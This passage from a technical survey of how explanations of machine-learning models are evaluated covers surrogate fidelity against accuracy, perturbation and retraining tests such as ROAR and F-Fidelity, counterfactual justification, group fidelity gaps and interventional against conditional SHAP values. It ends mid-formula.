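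In the debt and postcode example, losses are Y = X₁ + ε and the model is f = 0.9x₂. The table compares three surrogates, including 0.81x₁, the best imitation of the model that an analyst can build from the applicants' debts alone.

| Surrogate | Squared error against f | Squared error against Y | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.9x₂ | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| g = 0.81x₁ | 0.154 | 0.286 | −0.308 |
| g = x₁ | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.38 |

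Agreement with the model and agreement with outcomes rank the three surrogates in opposite orders. The perfect copy of the model has the largest error against actual losses. The surrogate x₁ agrees least with the model, but its error of 0.25 is the smallest possible because it equals the variance of the noise.

The rankings cannot conflict if the model makes the best possible use of its inputs, with f(x) = E[Y | X = x]. Its errors are then uncorrelated with every function of the inputs, so the cross term is zero for any surrogate, and the error against outcomes equals the error against the model plus a constant. The lender's model does not meet this condition because it does not use debt. But it makes the best possible use of postcode, so the rankings do not conflict among surrogates that use postcode alone. For example, g = 0.5x₂ has an error of 0.16 against f and 0.44 + 0.16 = 0.60 against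 Y.

The two kinds of agreement can therefore conflict only when the model makes errors that a better model could have avoided using the same inputs. Such models are common, and people have the most reason to examine them. Bewley remarks that if we knew a model was perfect, we might have much less incentive to explain it.

The decomposition also suggests why extracted rules sometimes outperform a network. Suppose outcomes follow a straight line plus noise with variance 0.25, and the network has learned the line plus some spurious wiggles. If the wiggles have variance 0.1 and are uncorrelated with the line and the noise, the network's squared error is 0.35. A linear surrogate is too simple to copy the wiggles, so it recovers the line. Its squared error against the outcomes is 0.25, lower than the network's, even though its squared error against the network is 0.1.

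### Linear surrogates for insurance costs and house prices

Eshbaugh tested this divergence by comparing three models on each dataset: a neural network trained on the outcomes, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs, and an ordinary linear regression trained directly on the outcomes. The regression is a baseline that shows how well a linear model can do without using the network.

The fidelity measure was checked on a synthetic dataset in which the outcome was x·sin(x) plus a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network had an R² of 0.98 against the outcomes, while the baseline and the surrogate each had about −0.01. The surrogate's fidelity was also −0.01, which correctly indicated that no straight line could describe the network.

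On the insurance data, the surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92. Measured against actual costs, R² was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for the linear regression baseline and 0.67 for the surrogate. The surrogate therefore predicted costs less accurately than linear regression, although someone who knew only its fidelity score might expect it to retain most of the network's advantage over that baseline.

The direction of this result follows from a definition. The best linear fit to the outcomes is at least as accurate as any other linear function on the distribution where it is best, so a linear surrogate cannot be more accurate on that distribution, however good the network is. In the lender's example, the surrogate 0.81x₁ has a larger error against losses than the direct fit x₁. A surrogate can still be more accurate than the model, as both linear functions are in this example.

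The size of the gap is less expected. Let b be the best linear fit to Y and g the best linear fit to f, on the same distribution. The errors of b are uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs, so

E(Y − g)² = E(Y − b)² + E(b − g)².

The difference b − g is the best linear fit to Y − f, the network's errors, so its mean square cannot exceed theirs. Dividing by the variance of Y gives a ceiling on how far the surrogate can fall below the baseline:

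R²(b, Y) − R²(g, Y) ≤ 1 − R²(f, Y).

For the insurance data, the ceiling is 0.13 and the reported gap is 0.11. Taken at face value, this means a linear formula could predict most of the network's errors, and adding it to the network would raise R² from 0.87 to 0.98. A well-trained network should not leave such a simple error uncorrected. The calculation is exact only when fitting and scoring use the same distribution, so differences between training and test records may account for part of the gap. The network may also have been poorly fitted. A gap of 0.11 is close to the largest possible for a network this accurate and is a poor guide to the typical gap.

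The insurance result is also a single case. The abstract of Eshbaugh's 2026 revision mentions "several cases" in which high-fidelity surrogates did worse than linear baselines, but the reported figures show this only for insurance. The original 2025 version also covered concrete strength and California house prices. On the concrete data, the surrogate missed about 36% of the variance in the network's outputs, and that part appeared to contain nearly all of the network's improvement over the baseline. The house prices showed the same pattern. These surrogates lost the network's advantage but did not fall far below the baseline, as one would expect when the advantage comes from curves and interactions that a linear formula cannot represent.

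In the 2026 revision, Eshbaugh used the California data for a different test, training the models on homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution, then testing them separately on homes from that range, from the lowest 10% and from the highest 10%. The table shows root-mean-square errors against actual prices.

| Homes tested | Surrogate's fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
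|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | About 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | About 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was almost the same for middle-income and high-income homes, but the surrogate was clearly less accurate than the network for middle-income homes and more accurate for high-income homes. Both models' errors were higher for high-income homes, but the network's rose much more. For low-income homes, fidelity was less than half its middle-income level, yet the surrogate's disadvantage was smaller, at 0.128 compared with 0.199 for middle-income homes. Across the three groups, fidelity did not indicate how the surrogate's accuracy compared with the network's.

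Eshbaugh attributes the low fidelity in the bottom group to the network being strongly nonlinear there. That may be right, but R² also depends on how much the network's outputs vary within the group, because it divides the squared difference between surrogate and network by that variance. If the network predicts similar prices for most low-income homes, R² can be lower there even when the surrogate is no further from the network than in other groups.

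### Faithful explanations of inaccurate models

An explanation can also describe a model almost exactly even when the model predicts badly. In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) studied symbolic regression, which searches for an explicit formula that fits the data. They asked a language model to describe each formula in words. A second copy then tried to reconstruct the formula from the description, and a program compared the two formulas at 200 random inputs. The description passed if the largest difference was at most 2% of the standard deviation of the outcomes. If it failed, they requested a more detailed description, up to a fifth level of detail.

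Explanations passed in 84% of 250 runs. On a synthetic trigonometric dataset, the formulas had an R² of only 0.12 to 0.30 against the data, but 90% of runs produced a passing explanation. On Friedman #1, another synthetic dataset, the formulas fit the data much better, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.79, but only 62% of runs passed.

Mayrhuber and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is independent of model quality. The comparison between the two formulas does not use the outcomes, so a poor fit cannot directly make an explanation fail. Model quality and pass rates could still be related, since a better fit may need a longer formula, and longer formulas tended to need more detailed explanations. The experiment shows that a description can be faithful to a formula that explains little of the data. Mayrhuber and colleagues consider this desirable, because users learn what the model computes whether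 or not it is scientifically valid. Users also need the formula's R² against the data to judge how good the formula is.

On Friedman #2, one of the study's datasets, the explanations agreed almost perfectly with both the model and the observed outcomes. The search always found the formula x₁·x₂, which had an R² of 0.997, and every run produced a passing explanation. But the outcomes came from √(x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))²), so the formula has the wrong structure and omits two of the four variables.

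### Model and phenomenon explanations for graph networks

Some software lets users choose whether to explain the model or the data. A graph neural network makes predictions about linked items, such as atoms in a molecule or papers that cite one another, and an explanation often identifies a subgraph, a small part of the graph, as the basis for a prediction. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, a tutorial for the software library PyTorch Geometric, describes two settings taken from *GraphFramEx* (2022). The "model" setting explains the network's prediction, and the "phenomenon" setting explains the phenomenon behind the data.

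In PyTorch Geometric's *explainer.py*, the "model" setting runs the network and uses its prediction as the target, while the "phenomenon" setting requires the user to supply the target, normally the true class. The explanation algorithm then looks for the parts of the graph that matter for that target. The two targets are the same when the network classifies an item correctly, so the setting makes a difference only for items the network misclassifies.

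The library also has two versions of its fidelity score, set out in PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*. Both versions rerun the network on an altered graph. For fid₋ the altered graph contains only the subgraph, so a low score is good, and for fid₊ it contains everything else, so a high score is good. If ŷ is the original prediction, ŷ′ the prediction for the altered graph and y the true class, each case contributes

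Model version: 1 if ŷ′ ≠ ŷ, and 0 otherwise

Phenomenon version: 1 if exactly one of ŷ and ŷ′ equals y, and 0 otherwise.

The score is the average over all cases. Both versions count a case as 1 when a correct prediction changes, since any change makes it wrong, and when a wrong prediction changes to the true class. They differ only when the network predicts two different wrong classes for the full graph and the altered graph.

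Suppose a network that classifies research papers by topic labels a physics paper "biology". An explanation consists of a few of the paper's citations, and the network predicts "chemistry" when given only those citations. The model version of fid₋ gives the explanation a penalty of 1, because the citations do not reproduce the network's original prediction. The phenomenon version gives a penalty of 0, the best possible result, because the network was wrong both times. If the network had predicted "physics" from the selected citations, both versions would have given a penalty of 1, even though that topic is correct.

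Phenomenon fidelity measures whether altering the graph changes the network's correctness, which is different from agreement with observed outcomes. With only two classes, the network cannot switch from one wrong answer to another, so phenomenon and model fidelity are always equal for the same subgraph. Choosing one or the other can still change which subgraph the algorithm finds. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) identifies a weakness in both measures, which is that removing part of a graph can produce inputs unlike those the network learned from.

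### Whether outcome agreement rewards hidden errors

The main objection to scoring explanations by outcome agreement is that it favours those that hide the model's errors. For two-class surrogates the formulas above show how strong this objection is. A surrogate hides an error when the model is wrong and the surrogate gives the right answer, which happens in a share q of cases. Solving the two equations for q gives

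q = (s − a + 1 − F) / 2.

For a given model and fidelity, a more accurate surrogate always hides more of the model's errors. In the earlier example, the model is right in 90 of 100 cases and each surrogate agrees with it in 95. The surrogate with 95% accuracy hides five of the model's ten errors, while the one with 85% accuracy hides none. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would pick the first, which makes the model look better than it is.

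A surrogate can have high fidelity and still reproduce none of the model's errors, especially when the model is accurate. If the model is right in 97 of 100 cases and the surrogate agrees with it in 95, the surrogate could be right in all three cases where the model is wrong, and in 98 overall. An auditor who studied only the surrogate would then find none of the model's mistakes.

Low accuracy is not a reason to prefer a surrogate either. The surrogate that was right in 85 cases reproduced all ten of the model's errors, but it also made five mistakes that the model did not make, and an auditor might blame the model for these. Which surrogate is better for an audit depends on whether it is worse to miss a real error or to investigate a false one, which fidelity and accuracy do not measure.

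The objection is sound when accuracy is the target, but Zhou and Bewley exclude accuracy from the evaluation of explanations altogether, which discards useful information. An analyst who knows a, F and s can calculate exactly how many of the model's errors the surrogate hides, while fidelity alone gives only an upper limit. Accuracy is therefore worth reporting even when nobody should try to maximise it. The cross term gives similar information for numerical predictions, since a strongly negative value means that the surrogate's departures from the model tend to hide the model's errors.

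Defenders of outcome agreement can reply that many users want a simple model that predicts well and do not care whether it matches a complicated one. Bewley accepts this as a legitimate goal and notes that for high-stakes decisions, the entire aim may be to remove the black box completely. But a surrogate meant as a replacement has to compete with simple models trained directly on the outcomes. Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate would fail this test because ordinary linear regression predicted costs better. A complicated model can still help to train a simple one, for example by supplying probabilities in place of yes-or-no labels or labelling additional examples. The analyst can use held-out outcomes to check whether it does help.

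The reply justifies using outcome agreement to score a replacement model, but not to score an explanation of a model that stays in use. In the lender's example, x₁ predicts losses better than the postcode model does, and the lender would do well to adopt it. But if the lender keeps the postcode model and presents x₁ as its explanation, applicants will believe that their debts determined the decision, and the explanation will conceal the model's most serious fault, which is that it ignores debt.

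## Which inputs an explanation is tested on

On real applicants, the debt-only surrogate g(x) = 0.81x₁ seems to describe the lender's postcode model well, with an R² of 0.81. If an analyst instead tests it on invented applicants, drawing debt and postcode independently from the same bell curves, the average squared difference between surrogate and model rises from 0.154 to 1.466. R² falls to −0.81, much worse than always guessing the model's average output. Only the applicants differ between the two tests. Debt predicts postcode among real applicants because the two are correlated, and drawing them independently removes that correlation.

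Both scores are correct for the inputs they cover, but a reader may take a score from one set of inputs as evidence about another. The test inputs may be unlikely, like an applicant with very high debt in a very low-debt postcode, or impossible, like an applicant with a negative age. Even if they are all real records, the average score may hide a region or a group of people where the explanation fails.

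### Averages over a neighbourhood

If an evaluator divides the test inputs into regions A₁, …, A_K, the overall squared error is a weighted average of the regional errors:

D(g, f) = Σₖ μ(Aₖ) Dₖ(g, f).

Here μ(Aₖ) is the share of test inputs that fall in region k, and Dₖ is the average squared error there. A region with few test inputs has little effect on the total, even if the explanation is about that region.

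Burger measured how large this effect can be for local surrogates. The target model was a small neural network that separated two interlocking crescents of points. Burger chose 50 inputs where the network's probability was close to 0.5 and fitted a logistic surrogate around each one, using 3,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. Another 4,500 perturbations from the same distribution formed the test set.

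| Distance from the explained input | Share of test inputs | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| Above 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 |

The surrogate's error near the explained input was about twice its overall error. At the explained input itself, its probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. Burger also compared the surrogate with a constant prediction, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the network and 0 is no better than the constant. The surrogate scored 0.74 overall and 0.26 in the inner region around the explained input. All 50 inputs were on the network's decision boundary, where its output changes fastest, so the gap may be smaller for inputs farther from the boundary.

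The shares in the table follow almost entirely from the shape of the bell curve. In two dimensions, 1 − e^(−0.045), or 4.4%, of such perturbations land within 0.3 of the centre. With ten features, fewer than two in a billion would. A neighbourhood score for a model with many features therefore contains almost no information about the area closest to the input, unless the evaluator narrows the perturbations or tests the inner region separately.

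### Unlikely and impossible inputs

Perturbing features independently produces unlikely inputs when the features are strongly related. In breast-tumour measurements, for example, a tumour's mean radius almost determines its mean perimeter. When Burger perturbed the two independently, a detector calibrated to flag about 10% of real records flagged 66% of the perturbed records. It flagged 12% when the perturbations kept the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly related, it flagged about 7% with either method.

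Perturbations that preserve the correlations between features can still produce impossible inputs. Burger perturbed five numerical features from the Adult dataset of US census records: age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. When the features were perturbed independently, 72.9% of the perturbed records broke a physical limit, for example by having a negative age or more than 168 working hours in a week. When the perturbations preserved the correlations, the rate was 73.2%.

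Capital gains and capital losses account for most of this. Both are zero in typical records, and neither can be negative. A bell curve centred on zero puts half its values below zero, so at least one of the two features becomes negative 75% of the time (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). The observed rate is a little lower because some people did have gains or losses. Adding a correlation changes how often the two features go negative together, but each still goes negative half the time.

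The 73% therefore reflects the use of bell-curve noise on features that are often zero, and is not a failure rate for LIME. Inputs from LIME's own sampler broke physical limits in only 0.2% of cases, though this was on a different set of six Adult features that did not include capital gains or losses. However, 99.9% of its inputs contained a fractional value for a feature that the dataset records in whole numbers. An age of 38.6 is possible even if the dataset never records one, so an evaluator has to decide which rules matter before counting violations.

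### Surrogates fitted to real neighbours

Burger then tested whether the choice of perturbations changes the explanation. The model being explained was a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on the six Adult features. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted one surrogate to LIME's own perturbations and another to records resampled from the 150 most similar people in the training data, using LIME's fitting procedure for both. On the 50 most similar people in held-out data, the surrogates fitted to LIME's perturbations had a mean squared error of 0.01718, compared with 0.00642 for those fitted to real records. The two surrogates gave the largest weight to different features in 90% of cases.

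This test favours the surrogate fitted to real neighbours, because the test inputs were also real neighbours. A least-squares fit minimises error on the distribution that supplied its data, and LIME's sampler covers a much wider distribution. On inputs from that wider distribution, the ranking could easily reverse. The surrogate fitted to LIME's samples also had about twice the absolute error at the explained input (0.089 compared with 0.043), which matters for any explanation meant to be local.

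Unrealistic combinations of features do not seem to explain the difference in error. When Burger shuffled each feature separately among the resampled neighbours, which breaks up real combinations but keeps the values local, the error barely changed, at 0.00656. The wider spread of LIME's sampler is a more likely cause, although Burger cautions that the two samplers differ in several ways. Shuffling did change the top-ranked feature in 20% of cases, compared with 8% when Burger only redrew the neighbours. Surrogates can therefore fit the model equally well and still give different explanations.

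### What happens when a metric deletes features

Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and many tests for images involve deleting features and rerunning the model. An image model needs a value for every pixel, so "deleting" a pixel means replacing it, often with black or an average colour. The resulting image is unlike anything in the training data. If the model's accuracy then falls, it may be because the explanation identified the important pixels, or because the model performs poorly on such unfamiliar images.

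When replacing pixels lowers a classifier's accuracy, the cause may be that information was lost or that the classifier was not trained on such images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separated these causes in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original classifier could not use it.

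The replacement value can also decide which explanation ranks highest. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by how quickly the model's score fell as they deleted the pixels each method rated most important. Changing the replacement value changed the ranking, and they prove that this can happen even for a linear model. Take the model 2a + b at the input a = 1, b = 5. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by 2 for a and 5 for b, so b looks more important. If the same amount of noise is added to either feature instead, a looks more important because its coefficient is twice as large.

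Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing replacements they tested removed information without making the image too strange. They improve this trade-off by generating an image that produces no activity in the model's second-to-last layer.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve the problem by letting a model get used to the holes. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

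1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image, using the original model.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked pixels, say 30% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat for other percentages.

The more accuracy falls when the top-ranked features are deleted, the better the attribution. Hooker and colleagues first checked this test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put the informative features last. When the model was not retrained, deleting the useless features quickly lowered accuracy, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until informative features were deleted. On real photographs, three popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking, while two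 that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the attributions describe the original model, not the retrained one. They argue that a large fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original model used the removed pixels. The lender's model is a counterexample. An evaluator who has both features and retrains without postcode gets a model that predicts losses from debt with a squared error of 0.25. Retraining without debt gives a model that predicts losses from postcode with an error of 0.44. ROAR therefore ranks debt above postcode, although the original model ignores debt.

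This happens because ROAR measures how much information about the *outcome* the remaining features contain. It therefore partly measures agreement with the data, even though researchers use it to score faithfulness to a model. Hooker and colleagues advise evaluators to remove, before retraining, any features that the model is known to ignore. This would fix the example, because with debt gone from the start, removing postcode raises the error from 0.44 to 1.25. But an evaluator often needs the explanation to find out which features the model ignores.

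Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) identified another problem with retraining, *leakage*, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose a model has to classify whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR cuts a hole on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained model can infer the class from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score. Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills the holes with noisy estimates of the missing pixels so that the shape is hard to detect. It needs no retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%.

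The shape of the removed region also affects how far accuracy falls after retraining. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs without using the model to choose the pixels. The retrained model reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. An attribution method can therefore improve its ROAR score just by highlighting contiguous regions instead of scattered pixels. When Song and colleagues blurred existing attributions, the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Blurring cannot add information about the model, so this is strong evidence that an attribution can score better on either test without being more faithful.

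### Fine-tuning on random deletions

F-Fidelity, which Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) introduced in *F-Fidelity*, is designed to avoid both unfamiliar holes and leakage. Its main objection to ROAR is that the explanation under test decides what the new model sees in training. F-Fidelity uses random deletions instead:

1. Copy the original model and train the copy a little further on inputs with up to 10% of their elements deleted at random.
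2. Take the elements that an explanation ranks highest and delete a random half of them, but never more than 10% of the whole input.
3. Measure how much the copy's accuracy falls, averaging over 50 random deletions per input.
4. Repeat the last two steps for the low-ranked elements, where a good explanation should produce only a small fall.

For an image of 1,000 pixels, the limit is 100 deletions. An explanation with 100 pixels loses 50 of them. One with 400 pixels would lose 200, but the limit reduces this to 100. The copy has therefore been trained on deletions of this size, and the positions of the pixels deleted in training gave no information about the class. The same copy can be used to evaluate every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs new models for each.

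To test the metric, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from established methods and replaced more and more of their content with noise. This gave them explanations in a known order of quality, assuming the original was good. The table shows how well each metric recovered that order when deleting the highest-ranked pixels. The figures are rank correlations, with signs set so that 1 is the correct order and −1 is the reverse. R-Fidelity deletes random portions of the explanation, as F-Fidelity does, but runs the original model without further training.

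| Images and explanation method | Plain deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did at least as well as the other metrics in every row, and in one row it was the only metric to get the order roughly right. In that row, plain deletion and ROAR ranked noise above the real explanation. In the other three rows, R-Fidelity was also perfect, so deleting less was enough without the extra training. When the metrics deleted the lowest-ranked pixels instead, all four recovered the order perfectly.

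There was little to gain on text, because plain deletion already gave the correct order for a model that classified sentences as positive or negative. This may be because the text model was less sensitive to missing input than the image model. Deleting a random 10% of the input cut the accuracy of an image classifier from 73% to 42%, but that of a text classifier only from 82% to 80%. Zheng and colleagues recommend running this check first and using a simpler metric if accuracy barely drops.

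F-Fidelity is still partly open to the objection that it tests a different model. Its copy of the image classifier kept the original's 73% accuracy on intact images, but two models can be equally accurate while relying on different features. Zheng and colleagues found that using more deletions in the extra training made the copy more robust but lowered its agreement with the original's predictions. The extra training also uses the recorded outcomes, so if the lender's model could adjust its weight on debt, the copy would learn to use debt, and the test would then penalise an explanation that correctly identifies postcode. Training the copy to reproduce the original model's outputs seems better when the aim is model-level fidelity.

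Another option is to make the altered input more realistic instead of retraining the model. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a method that regenerates the input and uses random deletions of the same number of elements as a control. The explanation is still tested against the original model, but the result depends on how realistic the regenerated inputs are.

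### Counterfactuals with no data behind them

A counterfactual explanation is an altered input, so it can be off-support. A complicated classifier often has small regions where it predicts "approve" even though the training data has no approved applicants nearby. A search for the smallest change that reverses a refusal can end in one of these regions.

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, propose a requirement to exclude them. A counterfactual e is *justified* if there is a training case a such that

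- the model classifies a correctly, and gives e the same class, and
- a continuous path runs from a to e without the predicted class changing along the way.

In practice, they replaced the continuous path with a chain of closely spaced points. To measure how common the problem is, they sampled inputs around each test case, as far out as the nearest correctly classified training case of the other class, and checked which of the resulting counterfactuals had such a chain.

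Between 29% and 81% of test cases, depending on the dataset and classifier, had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The problem is often smaller than these figures suggest. In a dataset of iris flowers, 41% of cases were at risk, but only 0.05% of the counterfactuals around an average case were unjustified. The share of unjustified counterfactuals was highest in a dataset on criminal reoffending, at 27%. Laugel and colleagues also ran three existing search methods on cases where more than a quarter of nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The methods returned justified counterfactuals 63% to 100% of the time, and at least 94% of the time on the reoffending data.

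The requirement also allows off-support counterfactuals, because the path that justifies them may run through regions with no data. Suppose the lender refuses everyone with an above-average postcode index. An applicant two units above average on both debt and postcode index could get approval by moving to a postcode just below average. A straight path connects that counterfactual to ordinary approved applicants, so it is justified, even though people with such high debt almost never live in such a postcode. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression, whose boundary is also a straight line, never produces an unjustified counterfactual.

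An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model, which would approve the altered application. Whether to exclude it depends on who will use the explanation. An applicant deserves advice based on more than a quirk of the classifier, and a doctor has little use for an explanation of a diagnosis that relies on a patient unlike any on record. But an auditor looking for quirks would want to see these cases.

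### Gaps between groups of people

Testing only on real records avoids impossible inputs, but average fidelity can still mislead. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity separately for groups defined by sex or race in four real datasets. Overall fidelity was above 85% for every local explanation model they tested. Yet for a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, LIME's fidelity for the racial group with the lowest fidelity was 21.4 percentage points below the average. For two kinds of global surrogate for the same network, the gaps were 13.5 and 11.5 points. The gaps in the hospital and reoffending data were much smaller, mostly about one point or less.

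Small groups are easy to miss because they have little weight in the average, but the worst-served group is not always a minority. With two groups, the shortfall of the worse-served one is

average fidelity − its fidelity = (share of the other group) × (gap between the groups).

For a neural network trained on the Adult data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, and it was 6.9 points below average for the worse-served sex. Dividing 6.9 by 20.6 shows that the better-served sex made up about one-third of the data, so the explanations were worse for the majority.

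These gaps can mislead anyone who uses a surrogate to check a model for discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's error in measuring the difference in approval rates between two groups equals the difference between its average signed errors for them. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, and a surrogate copies every decision except that it approves a further 10% of all women. The surrogate then shows a 60% approval rate for both groups, yet its overall fidelity is 95% if there are equal numbers of men and women.

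Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, likewise argue that explanations should be equally good for different groups. This is harder to achieve than to measure, and the fixes that Balagopalan and colleagues tried had limited success. Giving more weight to cases that LIME's surrogates got wrong narrowed the gaps between groups on three of the four datasets but did not close them. Balancing the groups in the data used to fit decision trees did not reliably help, and in one case made the gap much larger. Explanations restricted to fewer features are easier for people to read, but they often had wider gaps.

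### The case against testing only on real records

Real records are the natural choice for testing an explanation of how a model treats the people it is usually applied to. They include no impossible inputs, and an evaluator can split them by region and group to look for hidden failures. But a model may also be given inputs that are rare in the records, or that become common when circumstances change. Eshbaugh's housing surrogate, for example, had much lower fidelity for low-income homes outside the range used to train it. A test on past records covers such cases badly or not at all, and Burger accepts that testing on real neighbours may not suit questions about hypothetical changes.

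Sometimes only off-support inputs can also show which feature a model uses. The lender's postcode model and its debt-only surrogate looked alike on real applicants, but drawing postcode and debt independently exposed the difference. An evaluator who excluded those inputs as unrealistic would have missed that the surrogate uses the wrong feature.

A model can also receive inputs that were unlikely in past data. For example, a refused applicant who is 1.5 units above average on both debt and postcode is told that debt drives the decision, pays off 2.5 units of it without moving, and applies again. Past records contain almost no cases with such a large gap between debt and postcode, but the model now receives one. The surrogate implies that the predicted loss will fall by about 2 units, but the model's prediction does not change.

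## Feature attributions that follow the model or the data

Off-support inputs can affect an explanation before anyone tests it. To estimate the model's output when only some features are known, SHAP has to fill in values for the others. The attributions follow the model's formula if SHAP ignores how the known and unknown features are related, but they also reflect patterns in the data if it accounts for those relations. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about which approach is correct.

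### Two ways to fill in the missing values

To write the Shapley value as a formula, let v(S) be what a group S of players would earn without anyone else. Player i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of players, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The last bracket is the amount that i adds by joining S. The first is the share of all possible joining orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, come before i. Two players can join in only two orders, so

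φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

No other rule satisfies all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total earnings, two players who always add the same amount as each other get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares in a combined game are the sums of the shares in its parts.

In an explanation, the features are the players and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. If R stands for the remaining features, the two main definitions are

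Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ].

The interventional version draws the unknown features independently of the known ones, for example by copying them from random records. The conditional version draws them from their distribution among cases that share the known values. The two versions give the same values if all the features are independent. Many papers call interventional values "marginal" or "off-manifold", and conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold".

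### Four answers for one applicant

An applicant to the lender has x = (1, 1), one standard deviation above average on both debt and postcode index. The model f(x) = 0.9x₂ predicts a loss of 0.9, and its average prediction is 0, so the two attributions must add up to 0.9. Given both features, the best predictor of losses is x₁, because Y = X₁ + ε. The table gives v(S) for each group of known features.

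| Known features | f, interventional | f, conditional | Best predictor, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Postcode | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The two columns for f differ only when debt alone is known. The interventional version draws a postcode at random from all applicants, so the average prediction is 0. The conditional version draws from applicants with a debt of 1, whose average postcode index is 0.9, so the average prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Putting these values into the two-player formula gives the attributions.

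| Attribution | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| f, interventional | ½(0 − 0) + ½(0.9 − 0.9) = 0 | ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(0.9 − 0) = 0.9 |
| f, conditional | ½(0.81 − 0) + ½(0.9 − 0.9) = 0.405 | ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(0.9 − 0.81) = 0.495 |
| Best predictor, conditional | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55 | ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45 |
| True effects on the loss | 1 | 0 |

Conditional values use the distribution of the data, but they average the outputs of f, so they explain f rather than the outcome. The 0.81 in the first table is the average *prediction* for applicants with a debt of 1, whose average *loss* is 1. The conditional values for f therefore rank postcode above debt, while those for the best predictor rank debt first.

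Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, identified when conditional values describe the outcome. They do so when f(x) = E[Y | X = x], because averaging f over the unknown features then gives v(S) = E[Y | X_S = x_S], the best prediction of Y from the known features alone. The researchers tested this with a random forest that used ten yes-or-no features, mostly about other drugs, to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These figures agreed with the conditional values of the original forest. The lender's model does not meet the condition f(x) = E[Y | X = x] because it ignores debt.

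Conditional values give postcode 0.45 even for the best predictor, although postcode has no effect on losses. Replacing f with the best predictor turns an explanation of the model into an explanation of how the features predict losses. Explaining what causes losses also requires causal assumptions, which the distribution of the data does not provide.

### Loan applicants and leukaemia genes

Chen and colleagues argued that the right version depends on the application, and tested one case for each. In one, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set the top-ranked features to their averages one at a time, up to ten. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

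That ranking could hardly have lost. The log-odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, and for a linear model with coefficients βᵢ the interventional value of feature i is

φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ),

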